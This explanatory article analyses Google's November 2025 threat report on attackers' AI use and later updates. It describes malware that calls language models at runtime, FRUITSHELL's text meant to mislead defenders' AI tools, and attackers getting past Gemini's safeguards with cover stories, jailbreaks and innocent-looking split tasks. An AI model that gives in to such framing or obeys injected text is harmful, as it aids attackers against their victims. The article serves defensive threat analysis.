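# Google Threat Intelligence Group's November 2025 Report on Threat Actors' Use of AI

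## What is the report, and what changed since Google's January 2025 report?

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how hackers, criminals and propagandists use artificial intelligence. Google published it on 5 November 2025 with the subtitle "Advances in Threat Actor Usage of AI Tools". Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks state-backed hackers, cybercriminals and influence campaigns, and combines two older Google teams, Mandiant Intelligence and the Threat Analysis Group. It wrote the November report to update an earlier one from January 2025 and to warn defenders of new techniques. The updates have since become a series. The latest, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), is dated 16 November and subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

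Most of the November report concerns large language models (LLMs), AI models that produce text or code in response to a written request, called a prompt. Google's own LLM is Gemini. GTIG listed four key findings:

- For the first time, GTIG had identified malware that queries an LLM while it runs on a victim's machine.
- Attackers were using cover stories, such as posing as students or security researchers, to get information that Gemini would otherwise have withheld.
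- The underground market for illicit AI tools had matured during 2025, and sellers now offered tools that help with phishing, writing malware and researching software flaws.
- State-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and China were still using Gemini at every stage of their operations, from researching targets to stealing data.

### Malware written with an LLM, and malware that uses one

The first finding depends on the distinction between malware written with a model's help and malware that uses a model while it runs. Attackers have asked chatbots for code for as long as chatbots have been able to write it. They fix what doesn't work and build the result into a program. This is ordinary malware, finished before it reaches a victim, and the model has no further part in the attack.

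In runtime LLM use, which GTIG calls "just-in-time" AI, malware carries a prompt and usually a key to an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Once the malware is running on the victim's machine, it sends the prompt to a model and executes the commands or code it gets back. Part of the program's behaviour is therefore determined only during the attack. This is a problem for signature-based detection, which recognises malware by fixed patterns in its file, because the harmful instructions may not be in the file.

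This makes the attacker dependent on the model's provider. *LABScon25 Replay*, a recorded talk by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne, pointed out that such malware tends to have its keys and prompts written into it, and that defenders can search for both. The malware also stops working properly if the provider revokes the key, as Paganini (2025) noted in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, a summary of the same research.

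Only the first of GTIG's four findings is about this kind of malware. The findings on cover stories and state-backed groups are about people typing questions to Gemini.

The security industry calls a state-backed hacking group an advanced persistent threat (APT), hence labels such as APT28 (Russian) and APT42 (Iranian). The November report uses the labels current in 2025. GTIG has since replaced many of them with a single naming scheme, described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026). In the new scheme, APT28 is LAKE RELIC, APT41 is SPIRE CASTLE, APT42 is CALANQUE ION, UNC1069 is MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE and TEMP.Zagros is MUDDY ION.

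### The January 2025 report

The baseline for comparison, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), examined the prompts that hackers had typed into the Gemini web app. GTIG said at the time that most discussion of hackers and AI was theoretical. To find the prompts, it took the technical signals it uses to follow groups it already tracked and matched them against activity on Google's platforms. Analysts then reviewed the prompts with help from an LLM. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reports that, according to a Google spokesperson, the research took place over the course of 2024.

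The report is good evidence, but only about how groups that Google had already identified used Google's chatbot, and only to the extent that they did not hide who they were.

Within those limits, GTIG found state-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini, including over 20 groups from China, over 10 from Iran, nine from North Korea and three from Russia. Iran's hackers were the heaviest users, and one group, APT42, accounted for more than 30% of their use. GTIG separately counted the groups behind information operations, which are coordinated, deceptive campaigns to influence what people believe online. It found eight such groups linked to Iran, four to Russia and three to China, and the Iran-linked groups sent three quarters of all the prompts.

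These groups mostly asked Gemini for routine help with debugging code, understanding published software flaws, translating text, and researching the organisations they meant to attack. GTIG said the Chinese groups' questions resembled those of an IT administrator trying to save time. One North Korean group had Gemini draft cover letters, probably for the country's scheme to place workers in Western firms under false identities.

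GTIG concluded that AI was useful to attackers but "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". AI let them work faster and in greater volume, but GTIG saw no sign that it gave them new capabilities. Their attempts to get past Gemini's safeguards (its trained refusals and the separate classifiers that screen requests and answers) were crude. Attackers pasted in publicly available jailbreak prompts, reworded a refused request, or sent it again. GTIG reported that these attempts failed. One group asked for code to flood a website with traffic, got a refusal, and abandoned the session.

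Researchers at two other security companies, SentinelOne and Check Point, told TechTarget that this matched what they were seeing. SentinelOne's Alex Delamotte added that a lot of code that helps an attacker looks harmless, so a model will write it without triggering any safeguard. A low success rate for jailbreaks in either report is therefore a poor measure of how much help attackers were getting.

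### What the November report added

| | January 2025 | November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | State-backed hackers and information operations, with a short box on criminals | The same actors, plus AI-enabled malware and a fuller treatment of the criminal market |
| Evidence | Prompts that known groups sent to the Gemini web app | Gemini activity, malware samples, and posts on English- and Russian-language underground forums |
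| Figures on usage | Number of groups by country, and shares of use | None |
| Getting past safeguards | Crude attempts, which failed | Some cover stories worked |
| Conclusion | Productivity gains, no new capabilities | A "new operational phase of AI abuse", though the malware is "still nascent" |

The November report's main addition is the malware. The January report had already briefly described the criminal market, citing forum advertisements from 2023 and 2024 for unrestricted chatbots.

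The table partly reflects what attackers started doing between January and November, but GTIG was also looking in new places. The January study covered the Gemini web app, the version a person uses in a browser. Malware queries Gemini through the API, so the study would have missed it even if it had existed in 2024. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that GTIG found PROMPTFLUX, one of its main examples, by scanning files uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, for code that contacted Gemini. Programs of this type may also be older than GTIG's first sighting. SentinelOne's researchers found one, MalTerminal, that relies on an outdated OpenAI interface, which Paganini described as a sign of early development, though the researchers had no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

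Russia shows how much GTIG's findings depend on where it looks. In January, GTIG saw little Russian use of Gemini and speculated that the groups might be avoiding platforms a Western company could monitor, running their own models, or using another Western product. The November report's one case of a Russian state-backed group is APT28, whose malware queries Qwen, a Chinese open model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face, so Gemini prompts alone would not have revealed it.

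In the January report, no attempt to get around Gemini's safeguards had worked, but by November some cover stories had. Attackers may have become more skilful. The change may also reflect a different kind of attempt. The jailbreaks in the January report were mostly copied text attached to openly malicious requests, whereas GTIG said of one of the November cover stories that the same questions would be innocent coming from someone whose story was true. GTIG didn't publish how many attempts it saw or how many failed, so readers can't tell whether Gemini had become easier to fool.

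Because of the same gap, we cannot tell from the two reports whether misuse grew. The November report has detailed case studies where the January report had counts. It does not give the number of groups using Gemini, their countries' shares, or the volume of prompts. Even the January figures would have been an awkward baseline, because they are counts of groups and percentages, without the total number of prompts. Unfortunately, GTIG did not repeat its January count, though it presumably could have, since it tracks the same groups.

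### The opening claim and the case studies

GTIG opened the November report by stating that, within the past year, adversaries were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains" and were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations".

But later in the report, GTIG ended four accounts of Gemini misuse by writing that the activity was similar to its January findings, which concerned "productivity vs. novel capabilities". The four accounts covered a suspected Chinese group that was getting help with unfamiliar cloud systems, the North Korean group UNC1069, Iran's APT42, and information operations as a whole. On information operations, GTIG added that it had seen no breakthrough and no evidence of successful automation. It could have made the same comparison to January in some of the other accounts. For example, under a heading about attempts to develop novel capabilities, it described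 a North Korean group writing code, researching exploits and improving its tools, all of which are on the January list of ordinary uses.

Strictly speaking there is no contradiction, because "no longer just" allows for plenty of productivity use and needs only a few cases of something else to be true. But "adversaries" sounds like adversaries in general, and the cases are very few. GTIG listed five malware families with novel AI features, and labelled two experimental and three "observed in operations". By its own description, one of those three, FRUITSHELL, only carries text meant to confuse defenders' AI tools. That leaves two families, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, to support the claim that attackers were using an LLM inside malware in real operations. That is more than the January report had, and the first appearance of a technique is worth reporting, but two families are weak evidence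 of a shift in how adversaries behave.

Google's other publications that day also gave differing accounts. Sandra Joyce, the company's vice-president for threat intelligence, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a newsletter for security executives, that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware in active operations (Joyce, 2025). This more careful wording fits the evidence better, but she drops that caution in the next sentence, which describes a shift "from experimentation to wider takeup of tools". In a short announcement, Google (2025) wrote more modestly that adversaries were "also experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations". Billy Leonard, a technical lead at GTIG, told Axios that this was not a case of "the sky is falling".

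Google's later accounts diverged further. In the next instalment of the series, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February 2026, the unit wrote that it had not yet seen state-backed groups or information operations achieve breakthrough capabilities with AI. Less than a month later, consultants at Google-owned Mandiant described the same year in Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) as a move "from experimental use of AI to full operationalization". The instalment of 11 May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), has elements of both accounts. GTIG wrote of "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers, and also that they most commonly use LLMs for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does.

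## How does the malware in the report use language models?

Four of the five malware families in the November report use a language model, and only PROMPTFLUX has a built-in connection to Gemini. Some summaries of the report wrongly say that all five call a language model, or that all five call Gemini.

| Family | Type of malware | What AI does in it | Model | GTIG's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
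| PROMPTSTEAL | Data miner, which collects documents and system information | Writes the commands that collect the data | Qwen2.5-Coder, through Hugging Face | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Dropper, which installs other software | Rewrites the malware's own code | Gemini | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Ransomware | Writes scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model | Experimental |
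| QUIETVAULT | Credential stealer | Searches the victim's files for secrets | Whatever AI tool the victim has installed | Observed in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | Reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control | Nothing | None | Observed in operations |

FRUITSHELL is a publicly available reverse shell, a program that connects to the attacker's server and runs the commands it receives. Some security products now use an LLM to assess suspicious files, and FRUITSHELL contains text intended to stop that LLM from detecting or analysing the malware. The program would still work without this text. GTIG did not report whether the text had ever succeeded against a security product.

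### PROMPTSTEAL

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails sent to government bodies (The Hacker News, 2025). CERT-UA is part of the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection (SSSCIP). According to SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), the attackers posed as a ministry representative and sent the emails from a compromised account. The attached ZIP file contained malware that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG and GTIG calls PROMPTSTEAL.

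A victim who opens the file sees something harmless. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload*, a technical analysis of several samples, describes one version that generates images at the user's request. Another opens a dummy PDF written for a government agency.

In the background, PROMPTSTEAL sends two prewritten requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model made by Alibaba Cloud, using access tokens that GTIG thinks the attackers probably stole. The first is for Windows commands that list the computer's hardware, running programs and network connections. The second is for commands that gather Office, PDF and text files from the user's main folders into one place. The malware runs the returned commands without checking them, then sends the results to a server the attackers control.

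Splunk intercepted the model's replies and found commands built from utilities that come with Windows. The two requests that GTIG published contain no information about the infected computer, so the model has nothing to adapt to, and Splunk's description of the malware as adapting its behaviour in real time seems overstated. Any variation comes from the model giving different answers to the same request. A competent attacker could have written the same commands in a few minutes, but using the model kept them out of the file, where a scanner could have found them. The requests are still in the file, and at least one variant encodes them, presumably to hide them from scanners.

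CERT-UA was the first to report the malware publicly, in its alert *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (17 July 2025). It linked the attack to Russia's APT28 with moderate confidence. GTIG says it discovered the malware in June and names APT28 without giving a confidence level.

GTIG called PROMPTSTEAL its "first observation of malware querying an LLM deployed in live operations" because a state-backed group had sent it to real targets. GTIG had already found PROMPTFLUX, but nobody had used it in an attack. The same seems to be true of MalTerminal, which queries OpenAI's GPT-4 for ransomware or remote-access code, according to The Hacker News (2025). GTIG didn't say how many computers PROMPTSTEAL infected or what the attackers took, but it saw newer samples with more obfuscation and a different method of contacting the attackers' server, so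 development had continued.

### PROMPTFLUX

GTIG found PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025. The malware runs a decoy installer to hide its other activity, and its author meant it to keep changing its own code. At intervals, a module named "Thinking Robot" would use an API key stored in the malware to ask Gemini for code that antivirus software wouldn't recognise. The module would request code with no other text, so that the program could use the reply directly. PROMPTFLUX would save the new version of itself in the Windows Startup folder, to run whenever the computer started, and the new version would repeat the process. The author also set the malware to use the latest stable release of a Gemini model, so that it would keep working when Google retired older ones.

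In the samples that GTIG examined, this cycle was incomplete. PROMPTFLUX could contact Gemini and log the replies, but its developer had disabled the self-update function by marking it as a comment, which the computer skips. The malware also limited its number of calls to Gemini. It contained code for copying itself to removable drives and shared network folders, but GTIG judged that it was still in development or testing and could not, in its current state, compromise a victim's device or network.

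One variant is designed to have Gemini rewrite its entire source code every hour. Each new version must contain the decoy, the API key and the instructions for the next rewrite, so one faulty rewrite could prevent any further ones. Defenders can look for the key and the instructions, which have to survive in some form however much the surrounding code changes. GTIG did not report that this variant had ever produced a working successor.

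GTIG has not linked PROMPTFLUX to a known group. The file names suggest someone who wanted money and hoped to trick a wide range of users. Google disabled the accounts involved. GTIG had said that PROMPTFLUX was not in use in the wild, but Google's subsidiary Mandiant later wrote, looking back on 2025, that it had observed adversaries "deploying malware like PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL".

### PROMPTLOCK

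PROMPTLOCK was an academic prototype, not the work of criminals. In August 2025, the security company ESET found samples on VirusTotal and announced them as the first known AI-powered ransomware. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned two days later that the prototype came from New York University's engineering school. The researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal during routine testing without clearly marking it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

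ESET was mistaken about who had made PROMPTLOCK. In its announcement, ESET (2025) said it had not seen the program in attacks and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. On 3 September, ESET added a note that the NYU prototype closely resembled its samples.

Two months later, GTIG included PROMPTLOCK under the heading "Threat Actors Developing Novel AI Capabilities". It labelled the program experimental and a proof of concept, but did not mention the university in the entry. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* confirms that the school created the PROMPTLOCK in GTIG's report. So one of the two experimental families shows what researchers can build but is not evidence of what attackers were doing.

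It is still the best-documented example of the technique, because its makers published a full evaluation. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the program contains written instructions and an interpreter for Lua, a small scripting language, but no ready-made attack code. A model writes a script for each step, and the program runs it. The program then has the model check the log for errors and asks for corrections if the script failed. The steps are to survey the computer, pick out sensitive files, choose and carry out an attack, and write a ransom note. The model sees one task at a time, phrased as an ordinary request, and never the whole plan.

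### QUIETVAULT

QUIETVAULT, a JavaScript program, steals access tokens for GitHub, where developers store code, and npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. It then looks for AI tools on the victim's machine, such as command-line coding assistants, and uses them to search for other secrets. It uploads what it finds to a public GitHub repository. The attacker doesn't have to supply a model or an API key, because the victim has already set up both.

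Researchers tie QUIETVAULT to the August 2025 compromise of Nx, a package that developers use to build software. According to The Hacker News (2026), which draws on a report by Google, the attackers exploited a flaw in the Nx project's automated workflow, obtained an access token, and published altered versions of the package. Installing one of these versions launched QUIETVAULT.

At one company, the malware ran when an employee's code editor triggered an update through an Nx plugin. Two days later, a group that Google calls UNC6426 began exploring the company's systems with the stolen GitHub token. In less than 72 hours it went from that token to full administrator rights in the company's Amazon cloud account. It copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's private code public.

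UNC6426 may have obtained its GitHub token with little or no help from AI, since GTIG describes QUIETVAULT as taking GitHub tokens itself and using AI to look for other secrets. Mandiant, however, described a case in which the AI tool helped locate and steal GitHub and npm tokens. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes the AI-assisted part of the supply chain attack as "attempted".

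The cloud security company Wiz saw the AI search succeed in hundreds of cases, while the AI providers' safeguards intervened in others. Wiz also found thousands of public repositories containing stolen data, so the AI search probably contributed to only a minority of the thefts.

### What attackers gain and lose by calling a model

The NYU experiments support the idea that malware of this type can evade signatures. Raz and colleagues ran their prototype ten times each on a personal computer, a company server and a small industrial controller, with two open OpenAI models. No two pieces of generated code were identical, even when the prompt and the machine were the same. This makes signature-based detection harder, but malware that scrambles its own code was creating the same kind of obstacle decades before LLMs.

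The model can also choose an attack to suit the machine. In the NYU tests, it could steal, encrypt or destroy files. It chose theft for the personal computer, encryption for the server and destruction for the controller, except once, when it chose both theft and encryption for a server. A conventional program could make this simple choice too, but it is harder to write fixed rules for judging which files are sensitive. On that task, the models found between 63% and 69% of the files the researchers had planted. A complete run would have cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.

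But the attacker depends on an outside service and usually leaves an API key and prompts in the file. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro searched a year of VirusTotal uploads for such keys and found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys. Paganini noted that most of these were harmless programs whose developers had leaked a key by accident, so a key alone is weak evidence of malware. The researchers had more success when they also searched for prompts and had an LLM judge whether the prompts looked malicious.

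The calls to the model are also visible on the network. Splunk published a rule that flags certain Windows processes, including Python and the command line, when they look up Hugging Face's address. This would be useful in an office where nobody works with AI models, but much less useful at a company full of developers. Seven of the eight detection rules that Splunk printed are unrelated to AI and detect Windows commands that list hardware and services or copy documents in bulk. PROMPTSTEAL has to run such commands whether a person or a model writes them, so a defender who monitors what programs do can catch it without knowing that a model was involved.

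Raz and colleagues argue that their type of malware would be hard to catch this way as well. In a monitored run, the prototype produced none of the heavy disk activity typical of ransomware, and its network traffic stayed below 30 kilobytes per second. However, it encrypted only nine files, and a conventional program that encrypted nine files would probably produce about as little disk and network activity.

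Models are also unreliable tools for attackers. The larger of the two in the NYU tests, gpt-oss-120b, often refused to write code that would read out the contents of sensitive files, and that step succeeded in only 10% to 40% of runs, depending on the machine. The smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, succeeded in at least 90%. But when the smaller model wrote encryption code that ran, the code followed the intended standard in only one case out of eight. An attacker could work around most of the errors when decrypting, but in rare cases a mistake could make the files unrecoverable, and ransomware depends on victims paying to get their files back. The larger model made no such mistakes. Its refusals weakened only the ransom note and didn't stop the attack, because the prototype still encrypted the files it had already selected.

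Attackers can avoid commercial providers by running an open model themselves, so that no provider can revoke their key. Raz and colleagues at NYU did this partly because cloud companies block malicious requests and suspend accounts. The attacker needs suitable hardware, however, and the NYU researchers used a separate machine with two data-centre graphics cards. An infected computer must also be able to reach the attacker's server, which defenders can block like any other command-and-control server.

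### HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY

GTIG's reports in 2026 described two further families that call Gemini, and each gets around one of these weaknesses.

HONESTCUE, which GTIG first saw in September 2025 and described in its February 2026 report, uses a prompt that Gemini is less likely to refuse. It prompts Gemini for the source code of a small C# program that downloads and runs a file. It then compiles the code in memory with a legitimate Windows component, so this second stage leaves no file on disk for a scanner to examine. The new program downloads the actual malware, in some cases from the chat service Discord. Plenty of ordinary software downloads and runs files, and GTIG thought it unlikely that anyone would consider the prompt malicious without knowing its purpose. NYU's prototype similarly gave the model one innocent-looking task at a time.

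There is no sign that HONESTCUE got beyond testing. One account had submitted the samples to VirusTotal, with small changes from one to the next, and one prompt was only for a program that displays a greeting. GTIG inferred that a single person or a small group with modest skills was working on a proof of concept.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report describes HONESTCUE as malware that requests VBScript code to modify itself. This is almost certainly a mistake. The February report, which analysed the samples and printed three of the prompts, says HONESTCUE requests C# code and does not use the model to update itself. The May report's wording also closely follows the November description of PROMPTFLUX.

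PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor first identified by ESET, uses Gemini to operate the phone's screen. It sends Gemini a goal and a text description of the buttons and menus currently visible. Gemini returns an action and a position, and the malware performs the tap or swipe. Early reports described one use, pinning the malicious app in the list of recent apps so that it would stay active. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the goal is not part of the fixed prompt, and concluded that the developers probably intended the module to carry out other tasks too.

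PROMPTSPY makes better use of a model than PROMPTSTEAL does. Menus differ between Android phones, so a script of fixed taps easily breaks, while a model that receives the layout of the current screen can work out where to tap. PROMPTSPY is also harder to disable by revoking its key, because the operators can send a new Gemini key or server address to phones they have already infected, though they still need Gemini to respond. Some of PROMPTSPY's other features need no AI, including an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button that makes the button seem broken.

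It is unclear how widely PROMPTSPY spread. GTIG did not give a number of victims or describe any particular attack. It found no apps containing PROMPTSPY on Google Play and said Google had disabled the accounts behind the malware.

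## What did state-backed groups and criminals do with AI, and how did Google respond?

In most of the misuse described in the November report, members of state-backed groups asked Gemini questions and used the answers in their work, much as they had in the January report. These cases involved no unusual malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group described the requests in some detail but rarely the results. It had the prompts, but the attacks took place on other people's computers.

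### Technical help

A suspected Chinese group consulted Gemini throughout an intrusion campaign. It researched targets and phishing techniques, then asked how to move between systems inside a victim's network, control the machines it had broken into, and get data out. GTIG said the group was unfamiliar with some of the systems it asked about, including cloud infrastructure, vSphere (which runs many virtual computers on shared hardware) and Kubernetes (which manages software across many machines). The group asked for commands to list the software running on a Kubernetes system. It also had access tokens for servers rented from Amazon and asked how to use them. GTIG presumed that the group wanted the tokens for deeper access or data theft, but did not report that the group achieved either.

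GTIG counted this as a productivity gain. A patient attacker would probably have found all the answers in public documentation. But a group that can get usable instructions for any system it gets into no longer needs a specialist in each one, so in this case it is hard to separate working faster from being able to do more.

APT41, a Chinese state-backed group, asked an AI model for help in August 2025 with C++ and Go code for several tools. One tool, which the group called OSSTUN, was a command-and-control (C2) framework, the software that attackers use to direct malware on infected machines. APT41 also asked about two public libraries that make code harder to analyse. GTIG did not say whether the group finished OSSTUN or used it against anyone.

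North Korea's UNC4899, known for attacking victims through their software suppliers, used Gemini for coding and exploit research. GTIG inferred from the group's questions about vulnerabilities that it was probably working on ways to attack web browsers and edge devices, such as the firewalls and routers that connect a network to the internet. GTIG reported no working exploit.

GTIG compared skilled attackers' use of generative AI to their use of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, toolkits that professional security testers also use. The comparison seems to fit APT41, which was writing malware long before AI chatbots were available.

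### How TEMP.Zagros exposed its own server

Iran's TEMP.Zagros, also known as MuddyWater, used Gemini for research while moving from publicly available hacking tools to its own malware. Its new tools included web shells, which give an attacker remote control of a web server, and a command-and-control (C2) server written in Python. GTIG called the move to custom malware an evolution in the group's capability, a stronger claim than it made about most groups. It did not say that TEMP.Zagros would have failed without Gemini.

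The group once asked Gemini for help with a script that received encrypted requests, decrypted them, and carried out commands such as transferring files. The script contained the domain name of the group's C2 server and the encryption key, so pasting it into Gemini revealed both to Google. Defenders who know a C2 domain can block it and look for infected machines that contact it, and the encryption key may let them read intercepted commands.

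GTIG said the mistake helped it disrupt the group's wider campaign and let it see the group's tools and infrastructure directly. It didn't explain what the disruption involved or how long it lasted, but this is still the clearest outcome in any of the report's Gemini cases.

### Deception

UNC1069, a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency, used Gemini to learn about cryptocurrency and find out where wallet applications store their data. It also generated Spanish messages to deceive its targets, including work-related excuses and requests to reschedule meetings. A fraud that depends on weeks of plausible correspondence needs many routine messages like these, and the group may have had few Spanish speakers. UNC1069 also tried to get Gemini to produce code for stealing cryptocurrency and a fake software-update notice that would collect passwords. GTIG described these as attempts and did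 not say what Gemini produced.

Separately, GTIG saw the group use deepfake images and videos of people in the cryptocurrency industry to try to get targets to install a backdoor called BIGMACHO, disguised as a component of the video-call program Zoom. The deepfakes reached targets, but GTIG did not name the tools that made them or say how many people they fooled.

Iran's APT42, which specialises in phishing, used Gemini to write and edit messages that appeared to come from people at well-known think tanks. The lures included event invitations and discussions of geopolitics. The group also used Gemini to translate specialised vocabulary and to research Israeli defence. The November report does not connect any of the messages to a particular victim.

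GTIG published better evidence of this kind in its February 2026 report, which traced a request to Gemini through to a real operation. UNC6418, a group of unknown origin, had used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Soon afterwards, GTIG saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. It is unknown whether anyone fell for the phishing, and the group might have found the addresses with an ordinary search engine.

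### Searching personal records

APT42 also tried to build what it called a "Data Processing Agent", which would turn questions in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The group gave Gemini schemas, which describe how a database is organised, for several types of personal data. It wanted to find the owner of a phone number, track a person's travel, or list people who shared an attribute.

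With such a tool, an intelligence officer who knows no SQL could search large collections of stolen records. GTIG said APT42 used Gemini to develop and test the agent, and that Google disabled the accounts. GTIG did not report how well the agent worked or where the data came from. Businesses commonly use LLMs to turn questions into SQL, so APT42 was not attempting anything technically difficult. It could presumably have rebuilt the agent with another company's model after losing the accounts.

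### Information operations

Groups running information operations used Gemini for research, translation and writing, and for help with tools to automate parts of their work. GTIG did not find the resulting articles in circulation or any sign that the automation worked, and concluded that Gemini had not given the campaigns a breakthrough. The failure to find the articles is fairly weak evidence that they weren't published, because the groups could have edited or translated them first.

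GTIG has since repeated this conclusion several times. Its May 2026 report also found no breakthrough, although the groups seemed to be getting better at building tools. The report also described videos from a pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, that impersonated real journalists, probably with AI-cloned voices. According to SecurityBrief, GTIG's September 2026 report again found gains in translation, writing and creating false personas, but no successful use of interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign.

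### The same question from a student and an attacker

After Gemini refused their requests, some attackers got help by claiming a legitimate purpose. GTIG pointed out that their questions would have been harmless if the claims had been true. Students and professional security testers have to learn how break-ins work, and they ask about the same flaws in the same words.

This makes the problem hard to solve with better refusals. Gemini would fail the many people who ask for good reasons, including defenders, if it declined every such question, but if it accepted any plausible explanation, an attacker would only have to supply one. The request often doesn't contain enough information to tell the two groups apart. GTIG could recognise these users because it was already tracking them, but an attacker whom nobody is tracking would look like any other student. GTIG offered no solution beyond continuing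 to study the differences to balance usefulness and security.

### The market for illicit AI tools

Criminals can buy AI tools that sellers promise will not refuse requests, rather than try to get around Gemini's safeguards. GTIG followed advertisements and discussions on English- and Russian-language underground forums and sorted the advertised capabilities into six kinds.

| Advertised capability | What a buyer could use it for |
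| --- | --- |
| Deepfakes and image generation | Making phishing lures, or passing the identity checks that banks run on customers |
| Malware generation | Writing malware or improving existing programs |
| Phishing kits and support | Writing convincing messages and sending them to more people |
| Research and reconnaissance | Getting quick summaries of security concepts and other topics |
| Technical support and code generation | Learning new skills and writing code |
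| Vulnerability exploitation | Finding public research and already existing flaws |

Sellers advertised almost every notable tool as helpful for phishing. Some of the other advertised capabilities are modest, and an ordinary chatbot or search engine would provide many of them. The sellers also copied legitimate AI companies' pricing and marketing language, such as promises of more efficient workflows. Many put advertisements in a free version and charged a subscription for extras such as image generation or API access.

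GTIG concluded from these advertisements that the market had matured and lowered the barrier for unskilled criminals. The advertisements support the first claim better than the second. They show that sellers think there is demand, and they show what sellers believe buyers want to hear. GTIG did not report testing the tools or give sales figures, so we don't know whether an unskilled buyer could do much with them.

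One of the products, Xanthorox, was advertised as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that could generate malware, ransomware and phishing content on its own. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that its makers had combined open-source software with several jailbroken commercial models, including Gemini, instead of building a custom model. Google disabled the Xanthorox accounts and projects it identified. GTIG added that criminals in general struggle to build their own models and rely on established ones.

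If that is right, the big AI companies have more influence over this market than its advertisements suggest, because Google's safeguards and account bans can disrupt a seller whose product depends on Gemini. Access to commercial models would also be valuable to criminals, and many of them steal it. Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* summarises GTIG's September 2026 finding that average underground prices for AI accounts and developer credentials had more than doubled during the year. SecurityBrief lists Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin among the accounts in demand. The price rise suggests that demand is outpacing supply, but some of that demand may come from people who want cheap access to Claude for ordinary programming.

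Some sellers of cheap AI access exploit sign-up bonuses and credits for start-ups, according to research by the identity company Okta described in ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. Others use stolen credentials, and the victims pay the bill. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that GTIG and Mandiant call this LLMjacking, and that in some cases it has cost companies more than $100,000 in a single day.

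Criminals also use legitimate AI products directly. GTIG's February report describes COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitates a cryptocurrency exchange and was probably built with the commercial app builder Lovable. In another campaign, which began in December 2025, attackers got Gemini, ChatGPT and other chatbots to produce realistic instructions for fixing a common computer problem, with a malicious command as the solution. They then published the conversation through the chatbots' sharing feature, which gave them a page on a website people trust, something an underground chatbot could not have provided. They bought advertisements that led people to the page, and anyone who followed the instructions installed malware.

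### What Google did

In the November cases, Google first disabled the accounts and other assets, such as developer projects, that it had connected to the attackers. GTIG then passed what it had learned to Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, which used it to strengthen Gemini's classifiers and adjust the model itself to refuse similar requests. Google said it also works with law enforcement when appropriate.

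GTIG also presented two AI tools for defenders. Big Sleep, an agent built by DeepMind and Google's vulnerability researchers at Project Zero, searches software for unknown security flaws. It had found its first real-world vulnerability and helped find another that attackers were about to use, which allowed GTIG to stop them beforehand. CodeMender, an experimental agent based on Gemini, repairs flaws. Neither tool prevents misuse of Gemini or addresses phishing or stolen passwords, but repairing a flaw stops any attacker from exploiting it, whichever AI model they use.

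### The limits of the response

GTIG ended most of its case studies by saying that the changes enable Gemini to refuse such requests in future. It published no refusal rates from before and after the changes, so outsiders cannot check this claim. It also didn't say how often the stricter safeguards block people with legitimate purposes, which was the other part of the dilemma it had described.

The 2026 reports contain some evidence that Gemini's safeguards worked and some that they failed. According to the February report, the Chinese group UNC795 used Gemini several days a week for research and fixing code, but Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create tools that violate Google's policies. But the criminals who published malicious instructions through shared chats got past Gemini's safeguards about a month after the November report. In May 2026, GTIG was still describing attackers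 who invented an expert role or a false scenario to try to bypass models' safeguards. It did not say how often this worked.

Disabling accounts has not kept the groups away for long, if at all. APT41 appeared again in the February report, asking Gemini to explain open-source tools and to troubleshoot and translate code. APT42 was giving Gemini a target's biography and asking for a persona or scenario that would win a reply. It was also using Gemini to develop malware. Some of this activity may have come before the November bans, since the February report covers the last quarter of 2025. In September, however, SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* still listed APT42, now called Calanque Ion, among the groups using AI tools including Gemini to find email addresses, research targets and translate lures. It also described UNC1069, now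 called Midnight Neptune, as increasingly building AI into its cryptocurrency thefts.

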